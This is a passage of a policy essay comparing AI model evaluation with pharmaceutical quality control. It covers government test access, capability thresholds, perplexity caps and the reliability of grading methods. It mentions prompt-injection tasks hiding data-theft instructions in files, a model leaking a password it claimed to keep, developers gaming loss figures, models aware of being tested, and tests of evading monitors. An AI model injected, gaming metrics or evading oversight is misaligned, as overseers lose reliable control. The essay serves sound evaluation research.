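Commentators disagreed mostly about what Britain should conclude. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, other countries lost out too, because the better-equipped laboratory had not examined the model. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two more years was "unserious", since Washington increasingly treats its lead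 in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its request within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, although neither the White House nor the companies had responded to questions. Butcher adds that the change also covered Google DeepMind. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, had reportedly lobbied for the change. The day after the Telegraph's report, he announced that AISI would keep its early access and said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026)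 reports that when Bloomberg asked him whether the arrangement would last, he replied that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on someone else's technology.

Narayan's caution is justified, because the reversal restored the old arrangement, in which AISI can test a model if the developer agrees and the US government doesn't object. Neither has promised to allow testing of the next model. In Germany, a manufacturer can't sell a batch of vaccine if it withholds it from the country's vaccine laboratory.

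### What a law could change

Part of the difference between models and medicines is technical. A chemist who has a tablet has the whole product and can choose the tests later, whereas an API customer receives only answers, and the model stays on someone else's computers. To look inside a model with private weights, a laboratory needs the developer's staff to give it access, and legislation cannot remove that need.

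However, legislation can require the staff to do it. AI testing depends on developers' cooperation mostly because of a gap in British and American law, which the EU has largely closed for models on its own market. Britain could pass a similar law. If such a law had covered underlying models instead of named products, sales of Fable 5.1 in Britain would have given AISI a claim to test the same model without Fable's safeguards. The AI Office's powers took effect in August, so it may already have had such a claim in September if Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 in the EU. ENISA had to negotiate because Article 92 gives these powers only to the AI Office and the Commission.

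A legislature could extend inspectors' powers to models that a company keeps to itself, as it already has for vaccines still in the factory. But while inspectors can see a vaccine production line, in a data centre they would see only servers and would have to be told which models were running. A law could make companies register their largest internal models, and unusual use of computing power might expose a company that failed to do so. But a small model, or a modified copy of a registered one, would be much easier to hide.

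A country's laws also apply only within its borders. Portugal doesn't need to test a vaccine that nobody ships there, because it can't hurt anyone in Portugal. But someone could attack a British hospital with a model available only to American organisations. The British government therefore has reason to test models that nobody in Britain can buy, yet it has little legal power over a developer that does no business there.

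Even a developer with customers in Europe may be unable to obey a European order. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June 2026, after weeks of negotiations, and that an American export control directive took it away within days. If the Commission had been able to order access that month, Anthropic would have had to disobey either the Commission or the American government, or perhaps stop selling the model in Europe. Testing in California might not have helped, because the American restrictions covered foreign nationals as well as foreign countries. A government would need an agreement with Washington as well as its own law to guarantee its testers a model in such circumstances.

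## What a test result is compared with

A chemist who finds 0.2 parts per million of a contaminant in a blood pressure tablet compares that amount with an approved limit to decide whether the tablet passes. AI evaluators usually have no such limit for a score, such as the best model's 67% on the DualChem questions.

### Specifications and monographs

Drug regulators and companies from the EU, Japan and the United States, working through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), agreed on *Specifications* (1999), a guideline for chemical medicines also called Q6A. Under the guideline, each test comes with a procedure and acceptance criteria, which are mostly numerical limits. The procedure is as necessary as the limit because two procedures can give different readings for the same tablet.

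The company that proposes a specification has to justify each limit, partly with data on the batches it used in animal studies and clinical trials. If patients in the trials safely took tablets containing 0.2% of some impurity, for example, the company has grounds for a limit near 0.2%. A specification is a short list of checks that the company proposes after studying the product at length.

A monograph is public and applies to a substance regardless of who makes it. The manufacturer's own specification covers one product and usually stays confidential. It adds requirements specific to that product, such as a limit on an impurity that arises only in that company's process. Public laboratories test against both. A new medicine often has no monograph in its first years because only one company makes it, so the laboratory relies on the approved specification alone.

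### Where 0.3 parts per million comes from

In 2018 regulators learned that some valsartan, a common blood pressure drug, contained NDMA, a chemical that causes cancer in animals. Nobody had expected it there, so laboratories had no limit for it and did not test for it. The Chinese manufacturer Huahai had been selling the tainted drug in the United States for four years.

Regulators then had to decide how much NDMA a patient could safely take. Their calculation starts from the dose that gives tumours to half of the rats that would otherwise have had none, which is about 96,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day. The acceptable intake, as EMA (2020) defines it, is the dose that adds a theoretical cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 over a lifetime. A risk of one half is 50,000 times as large as that. If risk is proportional to dose, the acceptable dose is therefore 50,000 times smaller than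 the rats' dose. For a person who weighs 50 kilograms, this gives

(96,000 ng/kg ÷ 50,000) × 50 kg = 96 ng a day.

A patient takes at most 320 milligrams of valsartan a day, so the limit for the drug is

96 ng ÷ 320 mg = 0.3 ng per mg, or 0.3 parts per million.

The same acceptable intake of an impurity gives different concentration limits for related drugs, because their doses differ. Patients take at most 32 milligrams of candesartan a day, so EMA (2019) allowed it to contain 3 parts per million of the impurity, ten times the limit for a related drug taken at ten times the dose.

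The calculation depends on several judgements. No experiment has enough rats to detect a risk of 1 in 100,000, so regulators assume that risk falls in proportion to dose, starting from a risk of one half. EFPIA, the European drug companies' trade association, prefers a different model of the rat data. The 1 in 100,000 threshold is a convention. Pink Sheet's *The Reaction To Valsartan Impurities* (2019) reports the FDA's estimate that the tainted valsartan could at worst have caused one extra cancer for every 8,000 people who took the highest dose for four years. That is 12.5 times the acceptable risk. EMA at first planned to tighten the limit to 0.03 parts per million after two years, but the later rules, summarised in *Sartan Medicinal Products*, kept the 96-nanogram limit. People can dispute any of these choices, but they can see how each one affects the result.

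### The same calculation for an AI model

The NDMA limit needed a defined harm (cancer), a dose-response relation (the rat data) and a known exposure (the maximum daily dose). For a model that might help people make biological weapons, a similar calculation could start from

extra deaths a year = attempts a year × increase in the chance of success × deaths per success.

Suppose an authority would accept an average of one extra death a year from an AI model. If ten groups a year tried to make a weapon and each success killed 100,000 people, the authority could allow the model to raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in a million. If one group a year tried and a success killed 1,000 people, the limit would be 1 in 1,000. Almost any expert could honestly say they have no better evidence for one set of figures than for the other, yet the resulting limits differ a thousandfold.

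The harm is easy to define, but the history is too short for a reliable estimate of the number of attempts. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax and botulinum toxin before it killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. A dose-response relation is even harder to find. Researchers can give beginners harmless laboratory tasks, with and without a model's help, but they can't let participants build and use a weapon to measure how many people it kills.

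The harm from cyberattacks is easier to estimate because they happen every day, so police and insurers can count them and add up the losses. Evaluators can also let a model carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. Researchers don't yet know how much damage outside the network to expect from a model that succeeds on it, because that depends on how well real victims defend themselves. They might eventually estimate this by tracking what happens after each more capable model is released, but the data would then come from real victims. A developer can estimate exposure by counting suspicious accounts on its own servers, but nobody can count the people who misuse an open-weight model on their own computers.

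### Thresholds that developers write

Without such a calculation, the leading developers describe dangerous abilities in words. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares that help with the tools people had in 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise each time a rival releases a better model. A model at this level needs stronger safeguards before release, and a model at the next level, "Critical", also needs them during development.

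These capability thresholds name a harm, but "meaningful" is not defined by a number, so OpenAI's own staff decide when a model has reached the level. Anthropic faced this difficulty in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In its trial, people with the model's help wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those written by people with only the internet. Nobody could have said how many attacks that difference would cause. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

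The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must define measurable levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and explain why they consider a given level acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in their tests, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code names four dangers that every signatory must cover, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but it sets no figures for the risk levels.

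AI developers propose their own limits, as medicines companies do, but a medicines regulator has to approve a company's limits before the product goes on sale, and the monograph sets a minimum for everyone. Under the Code, two developers could choose different levels for the same danger, as if each maker of valsartan had its own limit for NDMA. The AI Office sees the developers' frameworks and can object to a weak one. The American government's classified benchmark will have a common threshold for cyberattacks, but outsiders won't be able to check what it is or why it was chosen.

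### A limit on perplexity

A common limit needs a quantity that every developer can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one on 22 November. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, its loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N,

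and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a loss of about 0.69. Lower is better.

Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text (pretraining). They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Pachocki wants to measure the loss, or prediction error, after pretraining and agree on levels that developers will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

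*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732 in November. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

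The measure is useful because it sums up broad ability in one number and a developer can take it before reinforcement learning begins. Medicines control has a precedent for checking a process instead of the finished product. A company can release some sterile medicines based on the temperature, pressure and time of sterilisation, without testing the batch for bacteria. ICH considers those readings a better guide to sterility than the end test, but allows this only after the company has shown that its process reliably sterilises the product.

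Nobody has shown anything comparable for perplexity, which also lacks a dose-response relation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that after Pachocki published his figures, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity level.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

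### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures, released Anthropic's own, and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures:

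| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight scores. If leading private models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on how low perplexity can go could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers might also respond to the limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which would reduce its effect.

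Kaplan objects, second, that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a developer could change the end of the training schedule, or train partly for a different objective, without hurting the product. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some tokens in ordinary text a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder to tell from honest engineering.

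Even honest developers can't compare their numbers yet. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, but the companies used different texts and units. Results also vary with the length of the input and the way the tester divides up a long text, as *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) shows. A third party could fix most of this with a shared set of texts and one procedure. Larsen and colleagues think this would be fairly easy, and a specification has to include the procedure anyway.

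Third, Kaplan worries that a cap would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through the later training stages together, those with larger pretrained bases showed less misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being in a test. He also concedes OpenAI's main worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down where people can monitor it.

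Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, as long as a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would give people more time. That is a fair argument, since a cap, like a speed limit, can be useful without marking the exact point of danger. A control laboratory needs more than that, because it has to decide whether a particular model is acceptable. Kaplan's main alternative, a capability score taken after all the training, would cover o3 and be harder to fake, but nobody knows which score is dangerous either. His proposed tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it come closer to a specification, because they measure something people have reason to fear.

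### When the danger is the useful part

The contaminant NDMA does nothing for the patient, so a stricter limit costs only money. A model's ability to find security holes helps criminals break into a hospital's network, but it also helps the hospital's staff find the holes first. A limit on that ability would take it away from both. A limit on perplexity would restrict even more, because it would hold back cancer research along with hacking.

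Morphine is a better comparison for AI capabilities than a contaminant is. Too much of it kills, but tablets aren't meant to contain as little as possible. The specification requires an amount close to the one on the label, and other rules control who can get the tablets. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos works in a similar way, and so do the capability thresholds, since a developer whose model crosses one has to add safeguards instead of abandoning the model.

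An AI specification could therefore limit the help that an unvetted user can get from the deployed system. It might require that a team of experts, given a week, can't get a working attack from it. To stop developers from passing with a model that refuses everything, the specification could also set a minimum standard for answering legitimate questions, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, much as the amount of drug in a tablet must fall between a lower and an upper limit. Testing the deployed system in this way works only while the developer controls the model. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so for those models the limit has to apply to what the model can do without safeguards.

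### Tests that models outgrow

FrontierMath is a test of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI runs. When its hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. If a regulator had set a limit of 50% in July 2025, expecting it to last for years, models would have passed it within 14 months.

An older test called MMLU remained useful for longer. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. A model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Developers have since stopped reporting MMLU results.

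A test on which every new model gets full marks can still show that a model is over a limit, but evaluators mostly use easy tests to rule danger out. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses probably can't guide someone through making one. Once every new model answers all the questions correctly, the test can no longer rule danger out, but it doesn't prove danger either, because making a weapon takes more than textbook knowledge. The evaluator then needs slower and more expensive tests, such as trials with people in a laboratory.

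Epoch AI's capabilities index partly solves this problem. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, using models that have taken several of the same tests. When models score near the top of one benchmark, harder ones can extend the scale, so a limit of 150 would still represent the same level of ability after the original tests had become useless. This works for general ability. For specific dangers, a laboratory would need a separate scale for each one and enough hard tests to keep extending it, and every new test of weapon-making ability is expensive to write and risky to publish.

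### Limits set in ignorance

Food law can set a limit before anyone has done a full calculation. If the EU has set no specific limit for a pesticide in a food, a default of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram applies. That is roughly the smallest amount that laboratories can routinely measure, so it is a poor guide to how poisonous the pesticide is. Medicines regulators also use defaults. Many relatives of NDMA lack good animal data, and TGA's *Established acceptable intake for nitrosamines in medicines* (2023), from the Australian regulator, gives a default of 18 nanograms a day for the whole class. Regulators can set a higher limit when they know more about an impurity. The same document allows 400 nanograms a day of one found in rifampicin, an antibiotic.

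AI laws already contain defaults of this kind, based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶. Better training methods have made it easier for capable models to stay under these thresholds. According to 机器之心, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that were the most capable available, had used less than 10²⁶. The company has been asking since June for the threshold to come down to 10²⁵. The pesticide default doesn't need this kind of updating, because the toxicity of a given dose doesn't increase over time.

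The burden of a default limit also depends on what happens to a product that exceeds it. Food over the pesticide limit can't be sold, which is tolerable because farmers can usually grow the crop without that pesticide. A default that kept every powerful model off the market would be far more burdensome. One that only triggered closer testing or stronger safeguards, as Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 did, would be much easier to justify with so little evidence.

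Supporters of AI testing can also point out that the pharmacopoeias took a long time to write. The first United States Pharmacopeia came out in 1820, more than a century before Congress required evidence that drugs were safe. ICH still accepts that a company may have little data when it applies for approval, and expects it to loosen or tighten the limits as more data arrive. AI evaluators could similarly start with rough limits. But pharmacists could keep improving a monograph for decades because the substance stayed the same. Since AI models change, evaluators would do better to write their limits in terms of outcomes, such as whether a model can take over a well-defended network without help, and to replace the tests for those outcomes whenever models become too capable for them.

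### Testing a developer's own claims

An AI testing laboratory can check many of the statements that developers publish, even before anyone has agreed on a limit. Developers report benchmark scores, describe their safeguards and issue rules for how their models should behave. Food laboratories do similar work when they check whether a product's contents match its label.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. An outside laboratory could have gone through the rules one by one and written the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should avoid even white lies. A laboratory could write several hundred situations that invite a white lie, such as a user asking for praise of a dull poem, and count how often Claude lies.

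The laboratory would still have to turn a sentence into a measurement, and the developer could dispute the method. They might disagree, for example, about whether calling a dull poem "heartfelt" is a lie. Publishing the questions and marking rules after the test would let others judge the method. The laboratory would also have to choose an acceptable failure rate unless the developer had stated one, since no model follows its rules every time.

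The obvious weakness of testing against a developer's claims is that the developer chooses them. A developer that fears embarrassment can promise less or write more vaguely, and one that has promised nothing about biological weapons can't break a promise about them. Medicines law addresses this by making the regulator approve the specification, and food law by setting limits that apply regardless of the label. SB 53 partly addresses it for AI by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and by forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risks. A public laboratory could supply evidence that a developer had broken such a promise, even if nobody had yet worked out how much danger is too much.

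## Whether test methods give reliable and repeatable results

A laboratory with the right sample and a clear limit can still reach the wrong conclusion if its method is poor. Before a medicines laboratory relies on a method, someone has to validate it, which means showing by experiment that it is good enough for its purpose. ICH guideline Q2 sets out how to do this.

### How chemists validate a method

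Suppose a company wants a method for measuring NDMA, the contaminant that turned up in valsartan. Under Q2, it would investigate several properties:

- Accuracy is how close the readings come to the true value. The chemists can add a known amount of NDMA to clean tablets and see how much of it the method finds. Q2 recommends at least nine measurements spread over three concentrations.
- Precision is how closely repeated readings agree with one another, whether on the same day, on different days or in different laboratories.
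- Specificity is the ability to tell NDMA from everything else in the tablet. In 2020 FDA chemists found that a private laboratory had overstated the NDMA in some batches of metformin, a diabetes drug, because its instrument had partly picked up a common solvent.
- The detection limit is the smallest amount that the method can reliably find.
- Robustness is how well the method copes with small changes in procedure, such as a slightly warmer instrument.

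A common formula for the detection limit is

3.3 × σ ÷ S,

where σ is the standard deviation of readings from clean samples and S is how much the reading rises for each extra unit of NDMA. If the chemist raises the alarm at readings more than 1.65σ above the clean average, about 5% of clean samples cause a false alarm. For the method to catch a contaminated sample 95% of the time, the sample has to average another 1.65σ above that line, or 3.3σ in all. Dividing by S turns this reading into a concentration. If σ is 2 and S is 200 per part per million, the detection limit is 0.033 parts per million, about a ninth of the limit for valsartan.

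Instruments drift, so even a validated method needs checking on the day. The chemist measures a reference standard along with the tablet and calculates

amount in tablet = amount in standard × (tablet reading ÷ standard reading).

If an instrument reads 5% high on the day of a test, it does so for both the sample and the reference standard, so the error cancels out when the two are compared. Laboratories can establish the purity of a simple chemical independently, but they can't do this for many biological products, so the World Health Organization chooses one preparation and declares how many units it contains. In 2020 it did this with pooled plasma from people who had recovered from COVID-19, which let laboratories express their antibody readings in the same units.

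### Three joint exercises

Much of the evidence about AI test methods comes from three exercises that members of the international network of AI institutes ran together.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; cyberattack tasks | Mainly Singapore; United Kingdom for cyberattacks |
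| July 2025 | Unnamed | Fraud and leaks of private data in nine languages; cyberattack tasks | Mainly Singapore; United Kingdom, EU AI Office and Australia for cyberattacks |

Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea also helped with the second and third exercises, for example by translating questions and marking answers. The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. All these models are now old, but most of the institutes' difficulties came from the tests rather than the models.

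### Models that mark other models

A short program can mark answers to a school mathematics problem because there is one right answer. It can't judge whether a reply would help a tax evader, so evaluators often have a second model, the grader, mark the answers of the model being tested. The grader is part of the test method, and evaluators check its accuracy by comparing its marks with those people give.

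*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the February 2025 exercise, the grader and human markers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%. The grader often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. In one French test, a model replied that it could not reveal the system's password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012". This was the actual password, but the grader marked it as kept secret.

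An overall disagreement rate can hide how bad a grader is at finding harm, because most answers are harmless. Japan's institute compared verdicts on 400 Japanese answers from each of two models:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that humans found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Number of these that the grader caught | 41 | 11 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |

For the second model, the grader and the humans disagreed about acceptability in fewer than 5% of cases, yet the grader missed almost two-thirds of the unacceptable answers.

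A laboratory can correct for an automated grader's errors if it knows how common they are, but the error rate can differ between models, so people need to mark a fresh sample for each new one. The grader caught about half of the first model's unacceptable answers, so doubling its count gives roughly the right total. The same correction gives 22 unacceptable answers for the second model, where humans found 30.

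Human markers are an imperfect reference too. In this exercise they could see the grader's verdicts, which may have influenced them. They also disagreed about what counts as harm. French and English markers reached different verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection because they differed on whether the answers gave enough detail to act on. The Canadian team marked Cantonese answers under Canadian law, where T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright, so a request meant to test for piracy became harmless. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that markers found room for interpretation even within one language, despite detailed marking guides.

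Agents are harder to grade because the grader has to judge a long series of actions. In the July 2025 exercise, two AI graders disagreed with humans in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Humans failed these agents for starting the task, but some AI graders passed them because they hadn't finished it. Current models may well be better graders, but a laboratory would have to check that.

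### Variation between runs

In the cyberattack part of the July 2025 exercise, two models each made ten attempts at each of 79 tasks from a set called Intercode. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the tasks, and the other did so on 39. With only one attempt per task, the scores would have depended partly on luck.

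Repeating the attempts helps only up to a point. If a test has n tasks and the model attempts each one k times, the variance of its score (the square of the standard error) is roughly

B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × k),

where B reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty and W how much results vary between attempts at the same task. Extra attempts reduce only the second term. Suppose that a model always solves a quarter of 79 tasks, never solves another quarter, and has an even chance on the rest. B and W are then both 0.125. The standard error is 5.6 percentage points with one attempt per task, 4.4 with five and 4.2 with ten, and no number of attempts brings it below 4.0. Seah and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. A laboratory that wants a more precise figure needs more tasks. NIST has published a statistical method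 for separating these sources of variation, called AI 800-3, and tried it on 22 leading models.

The average may not be the right figure to report. An attacker who can try ten times needs only one success, so a laboratory worried about attacks should also count the tasks that the model solved at least once. A railway that lets its assistant issue refunds needs consistent results, and an assistant that is right 70% of the time may fail on any request. Models with the same average can also fail in different ways. Some always fail on the same few tasks, which the railway could give to its staff, while others fail unpredictably. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on more than 500 test runs of 14 models, reports that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. The researchers ran each task five times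 and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

### Low scores for the wrong reason

An AI test lacks specificity if something other than the intended ability or behaviour affects the score. The July 2025 exercise included ordinary requests, such as reading a file, in which someone had hidden an instruction to steal data or money. On tasks involving private information, one model seemed safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team noticed that the agents more often failed to operate their tools in Farsi, and concluded that they were probably unable to carry out some of the attacks. The team expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

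Faults in the test environment can also make a model seem less capable than it is. One Intercode task required a file from the internet, which the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it all ten times. The instructions for another task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Seah and colleagues think that more capable models would probably have found ways round these problems.

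Even a test without faults measures only performance on its own tasks. One of the models succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on Intercode and about 11% on Cybench, a harder set of hacking tasks. Neither figure measures the model's hacking ability in general, so a laboratory that reported only one would mislead readers.

### Sensitivity to settings

In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems. The American institute reported a score of 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The teams compared their code and traced the differences to how they extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. About 60% of the errors Singapore first counted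 against the model had come from the test.

Chemists look for weaknesses in a test method by deliberately changing one setting at a time. In July 2025 the institutes did the same with temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. As they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%. The other model was much less sensitive, probably because other settings already restricted its choice of words. The institutes' detailed results identify the sensitive model as Model E, but the summary of their report names Model F.

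Other changes mattered less than the institutes had expected. When the institutes removed a tool for running Python programs, the agents often ran Python through the command line instead. Adding advice on how to reason had no significant effect. The Princeton researchers found that agents often fail when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. The findings are compatible, because adding advice on how to reason is different from rewording the task, and the institutes tried only two sets of advice on two models. A laboratory would need to vary both the advice and the wording of the task.

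### When a test finds nothing

An evaluator who elicits a model's abilities poorly is like a chemist with an insensitive instrument. In the November 2024 exercise, the three institutes deliberately used different instructions for a reading test that included unanswerable questions. With basic instructions, the British institute measured a score of 73.3 out of 100 and the Singaporean institute 77.5. The American institute told the model to reason step by step, spent longer improving its instructions, and measured 82.7. If 80 had been the threshold for a dangerous ability, only the American institute would have found that the model crossed it.

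Failing to find an ability in a model is weaker evidence of its absence than failing to find a contaminant in a medicine, partly because a model's performance depends on its instructions and tools. A chemist can also check a method by adding a little of the contaminant NDMA to a clean tablet and confirming that the method detects it. Evaluators have no simple way to add a small, known amount of weapon-making skill to a model, so they can't easily tell how much skill their test would miss.

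Suppose there is an even chance, before the test, that the product contains what the laboratory is looking for. If the test misses it with probability m and never gives a false alarm, the chance that it is present despite a negative result is

m ÷ (1 + m).

Suppose there is a 50% chance, before testing, that a contaminant is in a food or that an AI model has a dangerous capability, and that the test gives no false positives. If the test misses 5% of the cases where the problem is present, as it does for a contaminant at the detection limit, a negative result still leaves about a 5% chance that the problem is there. If the test misses 50% of those cases, the remaining chance is 33%. A chemist can measure how often a test misses, but an AI evaluator usually has to guess.

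Chemists have this advantage only for substances they test for, and before 2018 they did not test for NDMA. An AI evaluator can also miss a danger that it does not test for.

An evaluator can reduce m by giving the model better tools, more attempts and more computing time. The July 2025 exercise limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Doubling that limit produced almost no extra successes, which suggests it wasn't constraining those two models on those tasks. Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable model might benefit more from extra tokens, so a laboratory would have to repeat the check as models improve.

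### What the written guidance covers

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses many of these problems. Under this guidance, evaluators should define the ability they want to measure, check that the test measures it, compare the grader's scores with people's on a representative sample, and run several trials per question. They should also report the uncertainty, read the transcripts for faults, and keep full records.

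The guidance's most specific advice is about elicitation. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the instructions until the score on a set of questions stops rising may have found instructions that suit only those questions. The guidance therefore suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for adjusting the instructions, and the remaining 20–30% for calculating the reported score. It gives these percentages as a rule of thumb. With a small test, this split makes the reported score imprecise. If a model gets half of its answers right on a final set of 22 questions, the standard error is about 11 percentage points.

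The guidance also suggests checking for a faulty copy of a model by comparing a few results with scores published by the developer or others. This would have caught Singapore's mistake in mathematics. But a public laboratory that adjusts its equipment until its results match the developer's figures is no longer fully independent of the developer.

The guidance sets no minimum for how closely a grader should agree with people, so evaluators following it have to decide this themselves. ICH's Q2 also mostly leaves such figures open, but a medicines company has to justify its choice to a regulator.

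The guidance leaves out several kinds of test:

- attacks on a model's safeguards
- agents, although it says that many of its practices apply to them
- propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as lying
- studies of uplift
- assessments by specialists of whether a model can do professional work

It also doesn't cover how to design new tests or interpret results. A laboratory could use it for a set of chemistry questions such as DualChem, but would need other methods to test whether the railway's filter withstands attack or whether Claude tells white lies.

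American guidance fills some of these gaps. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft that covers agents as well as language models. A third of its structure concerns analysing and reporting results, and the international guidance builds on the draft. But AI 800-2 is also limited to automated tests, and NIST describes its practices as preliminary. NIST's November draft on uplift covers another gap. Another draft, AI 200-2, gives organisations a way to build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That may suit a company choosing software for its own use, but laboratories that want to compare results need a common method.

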